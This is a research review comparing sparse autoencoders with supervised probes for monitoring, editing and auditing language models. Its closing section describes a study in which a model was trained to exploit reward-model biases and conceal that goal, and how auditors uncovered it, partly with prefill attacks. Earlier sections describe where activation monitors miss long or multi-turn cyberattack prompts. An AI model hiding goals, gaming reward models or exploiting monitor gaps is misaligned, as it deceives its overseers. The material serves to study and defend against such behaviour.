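Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the test text resembled the training text, a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one on the original vectors. On the new data, it scored 0.048 lower. Testing only on text similar to the training text would therefore have missed most of the drop.

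The SAE did contribute to the linear probe's success. Early on, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues, which the linear probe might otherwise have learned. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also expose the flaw without an SAE, by looking at the tokens that an ordinary probe scored highest.

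The DeepMind team deprioritized SAE research after this and other negative results, including the AxBench benchmark's results on editing. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing is a poor test of whether an SAE has decomposed activations well, because even a perfect set of concepts might not give sparse probes that transfer better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, replied that harmful intent is a property people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good reason not to reject SAEs for other uses, but it doesn't make them better monitors, since a monitor only needs to detect the property.

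### Feature absorption

Sometimes a latent that looks like a perfect detector misses cases it should catch. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to fire on words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to forms of the word "short", fired instead. It had absorbed part of the first latent's role, since its direction included a component for "starts with S". When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

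The sparsity penalty makes this more likely. Let perpendicular unit vectors g and s be the directions for a general property and a special case of it. The special case never occurs without the general property, so its activation vector is g + s. Two latents with directions g and s reproduce this vector with activations of 1 each, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with direction (g + s)/√2 reproduces it equally well with an activation of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a combined latent for the special case and a general latent that switches off whenever the special case occurs.

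Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in a small artificial example. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the special case in 5%. The general latent learned to fire only in the remaining 20%, so as a detector it would have no false alarms and a recall of 80%, and all its misses would be instances of the special case. Similarly, if a latent for cyberattack requests had absorbed part of a latent for harmful requests, an alarm based on the harmful-requests latent could miss every cyberattack request. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test might not reveal this, because it uses imitations of passages on which the latent already fires.

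Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. None of these SAEs matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. SAEs with low L0 tended to have latents that were precise but missed many cases, while those with high L0 tended to have latents that caught more cases but were less precise.

To measure absorption, researchers first fit an ordinary linear probe for the concept, then use sparse probing to find its main latents, and count the cases where those latents fail. They distinguish absorption from feature splitting, in which a concept divides neatly among several latents, such as one for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l". *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a concept as split when adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that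 are real. A monitor can handle splitting by watching all the latents involved. Absorption is harder to repair because the missing cases may be scattered across many specific latents, and finding them takes labelled examples, which could be used to train an ordinary probe instead.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem. According to *SAEBench* (2025), they score slightly worse than other designs on the usual general measures but separate concepts much better. This improvement has not yet made SAEs clearly better at detection. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, including Matryoshka, newer designs were only slightly better as probes, and the trend was not statistically significant.

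### When SAE probes win

The clearest success for SAE probes is a system that finds personal information in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Privacy concerns ruled out training on real messages, so the interpretability company Goodfire trained its detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones (*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, 2025). The detectors used activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model.

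SAE probes had higher recall on the real messages than ordinary probes, including those that learn which tokens to weight. They matched a smaller language model trained for the task at marking the exact boundaries of names and addresses, though that model was better at finding at least half of each item. The SAE probe's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% for asking Llama the question directly. Prompting larger models with comparable accuracy cost 10 to 500 times as much as using the SAE probe. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

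Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real text may have been larger than the changes in other studies, and its SAE had fewer latents relative to the size of the activation vector, which may have reduced splitting. The task was to label each token, so the detectors did not have to summarise a whole text. Much of the text was in Japanese. On the synthetic data, SAE probes performed best in Japanese and in mixed-language text but not in English alone, which suggests that language mattered, although these comparisons used different SAEs. Goodfire also gave the SAE's activations to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. This tested latents as inputs to a larger detector, so it provides little evidence about whether any one latent is reliable.

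Newer SAE training methods may help with transfer. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports better results on unfamiliar data after a change to the training objective, but probes on the original activation vectors still did better.

Ordinary probes have trouble with unfamiliar data too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that both kinds of probe fail on new combinations of known concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. The three directions from the first section, 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how this can happen. Suppose a probe is trained to detect the first concept using only two combinations, the first concept with the second and the second with the third. Since the three directions add up to zero, these combinations have vectors −d3 and −d1, and the best dividing line runs halfway between them. The first concept combined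 with the third has vector −d2, which lies exactly on that line, so the probe can't detect whether the first concept is present. Another line classifies all three combinations correctly, and the probe would have learned it if the training data had included the missing combination.

### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described probes for their commercial models. Both companies fit the probes to activation vectors without a learned dictionary, and improved them largely by finding better ways of combining information across tokens and layers.

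In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that were often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change the average. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but in a long prompt a harmless token is more likely to score highly by chance. The team selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

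| Detector | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. When choosing the alarm threshold, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

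A second check reduces the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 10,089 of a million requests, 90 of them harmful. Suppose a slower classifier examines only those, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes a probe a good choice to pair with a classifier.

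Their system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 works this way. In a month-long trial on real traffic, a linear probe examined every exchange and sent about 5.5% to a second classifier. The combined system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or 500 in a million. If harmful requests were as rare as in the example, at most 100 of those 500 could be harmful.

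## Which dictionary is best for editing what a model does?

Someone editing a model might want it to forget how to handle dangerous viruses but still answer ordinary biology questions. An edit can fail by not changing the target or by changing other things. In most published comparisons, editing with supervised directions is more precise than editing with SAE latents. The size of the gap depends on the SAE's design and on how researchers choose the latents, and a few studies have nearly closed it.

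### One edit in two dictionaries

The earlier example of French legal language shows how the choice of dictionary affects an edit. The vector (3, 4) was 3·d1 + 4·d2 in a dictionary with separate units for the two concepts, and 5·d3 in one with a unit for the combination. Suppose someone wants to remove the French but keep the legal language, which would change the vector to (0, 4). With the first dictionary, they set the French unit to zero. With the second, setting d3 to zero gives (0, 0), which removes the legal language too. The correct edit is 3.2·d3 + 2.4·d4, which changes both units to values that nobody could guess from their descriptions. Removing French legal language altogether would take one change with the second dictionary and two with the first.

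Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out a common way to edit with an SAE. They compute the reconstruction error x − x̂, fix one latent at a chosen value α, decode, and add the error back. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The edit moves the vector along that one direction and changes nothing else at that layer. Later layers may still respond in ways nobody intended, so researchers have to check the model's output.

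### Swapping values between inputs

To score an edit, researchers need to know what output a correct edit would produce. They can get this from an interchange intervention, in which they run the model on one input, called the base, while setting chosen units to the values they take on another input, called the counterfactual. They use a hypothesis about what those units represent to predict the output.

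*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so a 1 carries to the tens column and the sum is 42. In 30 + 47, nothing carries. If certain units represent the carry, then running the model on 17 + 25 with those units set to their values from 30 + 47 should give 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the model gives the predicted output.

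MIB compares dictionaries on five tasks, including two-digit addition and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with simple questions about the colours of objects and the other with school science questions (ARC Easy). For the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers suppose that a model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter, and they choose counterfactuals that separate the two steps. For example, the base question has "pink" as option D, while the counterfactual labels its options E, Z, F and L and puts "pink" third. Swapping in only the counterfactual's position should make the model answer C, the third letter in the base question, while swapping in its answer should make the model answer F.

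The fourth task comes from RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. MIB uses its questions about the country, continent and language of cities. Suppose the base prompts are about Paris and the edit replaces its country with Tokyo's. RAVEL's scores measure the two ways an edit can fail:

- Cause is the share of questions about the country that the model now answers with "Japan".
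- Isolation is the share of questions about the other attributes that it still answers as before.
- Disentanglement is the average of the two.

Replacing the whole vector might score 100% on cause and 0% on isolation, while doing nothing scores 0% and 100%. Both have a disentanglement of 50%, so only scores above that show a selective edit. MIB reports a single accuracy, but half its prompts ask about the edited attribute and half do not, so the same reasoning applies. (RAVEL is not a complete test of a learned dictionary, since partly random SAEs can also do well on it.)

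The last task is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The variables are the subject's name (here, "John") and whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause.

### Learned masks and DAS

A dictionary may have thousands of units, so someone has to choose which to swap. Mueller and colleagues learn a mask with one number mᵢ for each unit:

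new value = (1 − mᵢ) × base value + mᵢ × counterfactual value

During training, each mᵢ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the training objective rewards masks that produce the predicted outputs. Training gradually pushes each mᵢ towards 0 or 1, so each unit ends up either swapped or left alone. The researchers used this method for raw coordinates, principal components and SAE latents from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. All three dictionaries are unsupervised, but the method uses labels to choose units from them.

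Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses supervision to find the directions themselves. It starts with random directions at right angles to one another and adjusts them until swapping the vector's values along them gives the predicted outputs. The researchers choose how many directions there are. They used 16 for the carry and the answer's position, but half the width of the residual stream for the answer itself, or 1,152 directions in Gemma 2 2B. The subspace DAS finds for one variable can therefore be large, and DAS doesn't divide the rest of the vector into units.

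The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B as percentages. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Units swapped | Answer (ARC Easy) | Answer's position (ARC Easy) | Carry (addition) | Continent (RAVEL) | Country (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) |
| Raw coordinates, masked | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) |
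| Principal components, masked | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 32 (44) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) |
| SAE latents, masked | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) |
| Whole vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 29 (35) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) |

DAS has the best average on every variable except the carry. This is expected, since it is the only method that fits its directions to the variable, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as a reference point for the others. More surprisingly, SAE latents do no better than raw coordinates, and usually do worse. The raw coordinates are those of the residual stream, whose axes should mean little, so the learned mask must account for much of their performance. The comparison does not include MLP neurons.

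The best-layer scores for the answer are misleading. At the last layer, the final token's vector determines the next token, so swapping the whole vector must give the counterfactual's answer. This explains why the whole-vector swap scores 100 and why raw coordinates beat DAS there by 99 to 94. The answer's position is a harder test, and DAS leads on it by both measures.

No method found the carry in Gemma. The results looked better in Llama 3.1 8B, where DAS scored 65 at its best layer, but the researchers concluded that DAS probably hadn't found the carry there either. It worked when the counterfactuals differed from the base only in the carry, which also changes the tens digit of the answer, but failed when they were random sums. The directions probably represented the tens digit, and the model may not use a carry at all. An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about the model along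 with the dictionary, so a low score can mean that the hypothesis is wrong.

On IOI, the researchers used attention heads in GPT-2 Small and measured the error in predicting how much the model would favour one name over the other. DAS had the lowest error for both variables, though for the subject's position it barely beat masked raw coordinates (2.20 against 2.22). They did not test SAEs on this task.

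### What a lossy reconstruction leaves behind

SAE latents may have a disadvantage in these tests because their reconstructions are incomplete. Write the base vector as x̂_b + e_b and the counterfactual vector as x̂_c + e_c, where each e is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. MIB's procedure swaps latents and then adds back the base's error. Even if the mask selects every latent, the result is

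x̂_c + e_b = x_c − e_c + e_b

After latents are swapped, the activation still contains the base input's reconstruction error and lacks the counterfactual input's error. If part of a variable is in the error, no choice of latents can swap that variable completely. Raw coordinates don't have this limit, because swapping all of them gives the counterfactual activation x_c exactly.

The scores are consistent with this explanation. For the answer's position, SAE latents reached 70 at their best layer, compared with 74 for swapping the whole vector. On the colour questions they reached 65, compared with 77. If the SAE were lossless, its mask could have matched the whole-vector swap by selecting every latent. Poor training of the mask could also explain the difference, so it is unclear how much is due to the SAE's reconstruction error.

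Someone choosing a dictionary for this kind of edit has good reason to count lost information against a dictionary, because they can't edit what the latents leave out. But the result is weaker evidence that the latents themselves are bad units. The disadvantage also applies only when researchers swap values between inputs. When they raise or lower one latent instead, the error cancels out, as in the formula for x′ above.

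### More flexible supervised methods

DAS uses straight directions, and a model might represent some variables in a more complicated way. In a shared task that invited researchers to improve on MIB, one team added nonlinear functions to the training of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on RAVEL with Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler of the team's two methods raised the average for continent from 75 to 84, for country from 58 to 70, and for language from 63 to 72. On the carry it scored 53, against 54 for DAS.

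Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use, because the method can learn to compute the variable itself. The simpler method's failure on the carry is mildly reassuring, because it shows that the method did not compute a carry itself. But the team reported no carry result for its more expressive method, which is more likely to do so. A high score for a flexible method shows that an edit works, but further tests are needed to show that the edit uses the model's own variable.

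### Removing one concept from several

Interchange interventions need pairs of inputs and a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. A simpler test is to switch off the latents for one concept and see which classifiers this affects. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* describes two such tests.

The first builds on SHIFT, a method from Sam Marks and colleagues, and later became known as Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). Researchers train a classifier on data in which two concepts go together. For example, all the professors might be men and all the nurses women, so a classifier meant to recognise professions may rely on gender. The researchers then switch off latents related to gender and test the classifier on balanced data:

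SCR = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

A_biased is the original classifier's accuracy on the balanced data, A_edited is its accuracy after the edit, and A_clean is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 65%, 86% and 95%, the edit has recovered 21 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 0.7. In the original method, people decided which latents were irrelevant to the profession, while the automated version uses a language model for this.

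Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to many concepts and doesn't need a biased dataset. Researchers train a probe for each concept, switch off the latents most relevant to one of them, and measure how much each probe's accuracy falls:

TPP = average fall for the targeted concept − average fall for the other concepts

Suppose switching off the latents for one concept lowers its probe's accuracy from 95% to 60%, and lowers the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 90%. This edit contributes 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 to the score. An edit that lowered every probe's accuracy equally would contribute zero.

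Both tests distinguish between SAE designs and training settings, as intended, but neither has proved fully reliable. They measure what classifiers can detect in the edited vector. The model may use the concept in another way or recover it from somewhere else, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will change.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

A raw editing score is hard to interpret without knowing what a good dictionary could achieve on the same task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore first built a supervised dictionary to use as a standard. They studied the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified the attention heads that matter. Each prompt has three relevant attributes: the subject's name, the indirect object's name, and which of the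 two comes first.

The method is simple. The unit for a particular value of an attribute, such as "the indirect object is Mary", is the average activation vector over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Anna, they subtract one unit and add another:

x′ = x − u_Mary + u_Anna

They then compared the result with what happens when they replace the whole vector with one from a prompt that really contains Anna. The supervised edits led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time for every attribute and location they tested. (For the subject's name this is less impressive than it sounds, because doing nothing often gave the same prediction too.)

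SAE latents might divide up the task differently from how a person would, so requiring them to match these three attributes would be unfair. Makelov and colleagues instead used a search that ignores what the latents mean. For each prompt, it removes or adds up to k latents to bring the original vector as close as possible to the target. A dictionary does well if a few changes are enough. The limit is essential because even a dictionary of random directions can reproduce the target if the search may change enough of them. For the same reason, they measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed.

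One set of SAEs was trained on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and another on ordinary web text. With two to six changes, the first set could edit which name came first and, to a small extent, the indirect object's name, but these edits removed more of the vector than the supervised edits did. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes, and sometimes the search removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

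As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on IOI prompts with decoder directions frozen at random values. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, so the test does detect something about learned directions. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, the kind usually published for general use. The web-text SAEs did contain latents that fitted the task's attributes and matched the known roles of the attention heads, so they could help someone understand the task without giving much control over it.

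One reason is what Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. At one attention head, the names of the subject and the indirect object affected the output about equally, but the vectors for the indirect object were slightly longer. The SAEs learned many latents for individual indirect objects and few for individual subjects. When the researchers shortened the indirect-object vectors, the SAEs learned latents for more of the subjects. SAE training, like explained variance, gives more weight to the larger parts of a vector, even if they don't matter more to the output. The researchers also found that SAEs could split a two-valued attribute, such as which name comes first, into many latents without clear meanings, so changing the attribute required changing several latents.

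These first SAEs used the older ReLU design and had little tuning. A follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, reports that Gated SAEs consistently edited better than ReLU SAEs, and that TopK SAEs usually edited better than Gated ones. The later conference version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* accordingly describes the newer designs as competitive with supervised features. This is the best evidence that SAEs can match supervised features for precise edits, but it comes from one narrow task in a small model.

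The follow-up also found that two general measures, sparsity and loss recovered, correlated with edit quality, and that the correlation was stronger for sparsity. General measures may therefore help someone choose among similar SAEs for editing. They would be less helpful for choosing between an SAE and a supervised dictionary, which has an advantage they don't measure.

### Steering open-ended text

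Swapping names in a fixed sentence is easy to score, but people often want broader changes, such as making a model mention a topic or write in a certain style. They usually try this by steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to the activation vectors while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It also tested most of the methods as detectors, so editing can be compared with monitoring.

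They took the concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had at least one latent that was supposed to represent it. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method tries to bring in the concept. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

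score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so fluent text that ignores the concept gets 0, and so does text that repeats the concept endlessly. The averages over both models and all four layers were as follows.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
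| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

SAE latents did poorly at both detecting concepts and steering, and asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering. Wu and colleagues note that poor descriptions of the latents may partly explain this. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve steering.

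The linear probe is an even clearer case, since it was among the best detectors and the worst at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose the concept adds t·(1, 0) to the vector and something unrelated adds s·(1, 1). The weights (1, −1) detect the concept perfectly, because the unrelated part cancels and leaves exactly t. But (1, −1) equals 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), so steering along it also reduces s. If s has the same average with and without the concept, the difference of means is a multiple of (1, 0), so steering along it changes the concept and leaves s alone.

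### Choosing latents by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that poor steering often results from the choice of latent. It gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that the latent's decoder direction would make more likely if it acted directly on the model's output. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the latent fires. The output score measures whether steering with the latent makes the model produce them. Latents with high output scores steer much better, while latents with high input scores are relatively ineffective, even when they look relevant to the concept. Removing latents with low output scores improved steering two to three times and made it competitive with supervised methods.

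This fits the AxBench results, because descriptions of latents usually come from the text they fire on. It also means an automated interpretability score, which tests those descriptions, could be high for a latent that is useless for steering. The experiments used single latents from the residual stream of Gemma 2 models, so they don't show how well the scores work elsewhere or for combinations of latents.

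Jørgensen and Hansen narrowed the gap further. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and used the tags users had given them, such as "baseball", as labels. A latent counted as predicting a tag if it fired on a large enough share of a post's tokens. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs, and chose a steering strength for each pair. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though prompting still worked better.

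Their results complicate the case for output scores. When they selected latents without the output score, performance fell only modestly, so latents that matched their labels well usually steered well too. Careful matching against labelled text may therefore find many of the latents that an output score would find. In AxBench, however, labelled examples did not help with steering. The two studies used different concepts, selection methods and steering strengths, and it is not clear which difference matters most.

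Wu and colleagues start with a list of concepts and test how well each method can produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with many latents and tags and keep the pairs that match best. Their result shows that an SAE contains some effective latents, which is useful to someone exploring what a model represents. It is less useful to someone who needs to edit a particular behaviour, since that behaviour may have no good latent. With a supervised method, they can at least try to fit a direction to it.

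Using several latents may help when a concept is split across them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, so adding them can improve the selection.

The evidence on sparsity is mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with low and high L0 steered about equally well. But *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty to an otherwise identical one trained with an L2 penalty, which shrinks activations without making most of them zero. Both could move a representation to the intended class, but the sparse one caused less movement relative to the other classes in all three models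 tested. Some sparsity may therefore reduce side effects, even if adding more helps little.

### Unlearning

Removing knowledge is harder than adding a topic, because a model may be able to reach the same answer in several ways. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models fail questions about hazardous biology. Setting the relevant latents to zero had little effect. They had to set the latents to negative values, which moves the vector in the opposite direction rather than just removing the latents' contribution.

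Editing single latents could remove the knowledge behind some of the biology questions with few side effects outside biology. Covering more topics required editing several latents at once, and the side effects then matched or exceeded those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing method that fine-tunes the model. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a more selective approach, which fixes latents at a chosen value only under certain conditions. This can leave unrelated text alone only if the condition is met on the right text, so success depends on detecting that text as well as on the direction of the edit.

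## Which dictionary is best for auditing a model for problems nobody has named?

An auditor looks for an undesired behaviour or goal in a model without knowing beforehand what it is. For example, the model might favour one country's interests in policy discussions or tailor its answers to whatever system grades them. Supervised directions can't help at this stage because they require labelled examples, which nobody has yet, but an unsupervised dictionary gives the auditor a list of features to search. SAE latents have helped people find problems that researchers planted in models, though methods that use no dictionary have usually done at least as well. There is little evidence about which dictionary is best.

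### How searching differs from detecting

A monitor has to catch nearly every instance of the property it tracks, but an auditor may need only one good clue. Even the unreliable watermelon latent could provide one if it fired on a text that had nothing to do with fruit. The auditor could then investigate that clue without using the latent again.

The hard part is finding a latent that points to the problem. Nobody can read a million latents, so auditors usually pick some text, rank the latents by how strongly they fire on it, and read down the list. The relevant latent has to rank high enough for them to reach it, and its description has to make sense to someone who doesn't yet know what the problem is. Auditors also lose time on latents that look suspicious but turn out to be irrelevant. Reconstruction accuracy and sparsity don't measure any of these things.

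### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. By "unknown" they mean concepts the researcher couldn't have named in advance, even if they are familiar once found. They point out that the tests in which SAEs did badly, such as sparse probing, AxBench and unlearning, all begin with a named concept, while in their positive examples the task is to find the concept.

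One of these examples is a method for finding how texts differ, such as why some news headlines attract more readers. Researchers train an SAE on embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text), select the latents that best predict the outcome, and have a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. One of the other methods selected raw coordinates of the embeddings instead of SAE latents. The learned dictionary did better than the raw coordinates in this rare direct comparison of two dictionaries for discovery.

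However, the headline data include a measured outcome for every text, and researchers can use these outcomes to choose which latents to read. An auditor has no such outcomes to use, because nobody has labeled which of a model's answers come from a hidden goal.

Peng and colleagues also argue that mistakes matter less in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and check the hypothesis. This catches false leads, but if the dictionary has no latent for a problem, researchers have no hypothesis to check.

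Their argument applies to any unsupervised dictionary, including MLP neurons and principal components, which also give an auditor a list. They prefer SAEs on the grounds that latents are easier to describe accurately than neurons. The choice between dictionaries therefore depends on how readable their units are, which automated interpretability scores measure only imperfectly.

### Finding differences by reading the outputs

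A language model can also produce a list of unknown concepts, without any dictionary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an SAE at finding unexpected differences between two models, using both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. For the first method, a language model noted how each pair of answers differed, and the researchers grouped and summarised the notes. For the SAE method, they ran all the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looked for latents that fired more often on one model's answers.

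Both approaches ended in written hypotheses, which the researchers tested on 500 new prompts:

frequency = prompts on which the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which the predicted model shows it more / prompts on which it appears

Accuracy and frequency can differ widely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts).

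Overall, the approaches did about equally well on both measures, but they described what they found differently. When a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language model approach reported that the new version used tables to organise information, while the SAE approach reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model approach detected that the financial-advice model's answers were shorter than the original's, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

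Neither approach found the planted problem in a third case, a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the sampled prompts. An SAE on the model's own activations might have revealed it, but the SAE in this study was used only on the finished text. The study therefore casts doubt on SAEs as tools for analysing text, which is how the headline researchers used them. It doesn't test the main reason to use them in an audit, which is that a model's activations may contain information missing from its answers.

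### A blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditors who did have access to a model's activations. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described 52 odd biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It began to exploit the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it to keep this goal secret.

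Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, including a sample of 4.5 million texts, about 450 of which were the invented documents. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE latent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
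| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Questioning, then an SAE latent | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Questioning, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | None | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1's time is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because the teams were not fixed in advance. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs. One member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, so the organisers made that person Team 1 and let the rest continue as Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest person in a larger group. The remaining SAE users took longer than the team without SAEs.

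The researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents fired on the final full stop. A latent almost 200 places down the list had the invented documents as its strongest examples. It would have ranked much higher on the word "behaviors". Team 2 catalogued strange behaviours, put several of them into one prompt, and found a similar latent in eighth place.

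Team 3 used prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When the answer began with a note about what not to mention, the model sometimes went on to mention reward models. The team was about to search the data for "reward models", but first found one of the invented documents by searching for a name that happened to recur in them.

### What the latents added

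After the game, Marks and colleagues tried Team 1's sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to the query. One of the invented documents came 20th. The search didn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success doesn't show that the SAE had exposed hidden knowledge. The latent may simply have responded to text about AI systems behaving badly.

In other cases the latents did better than the search. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives the example of an omelette recipe in which the model has included chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text finds only more recipes. But the latents that fire while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model biases, and changing their values affects whether the chocolate appears. (The direction of the effect was often wrong, since strengthening a bias latent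 sometimes made the biased behaviour less likely.)

An even simpler method was to list the latents that fire on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 of about a million latents fired on this marker more than 90% of the time, and two of those were for reward-model biases. An auditor who had no idea what was wrong could read all 83 in an afternoon. However, the researchers thought of this method only after noticing a bias latent firing on the marker, so a blind auditor might not have tried it.

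The researchers also compared the SAEs used in the game, which were trained on 96.6% ordinary text and 3.4% chat transcripts, with SAEs trained on the ordinary text alone, which included the invented documents. The SAEs trained without chat transcripts had better latents for the biases. The researchers suspect that even a little chat data merges several aspects of the assistant into one general latent. If so, a dictionary's training text may matter as much to an auditor as the dictionary's design.

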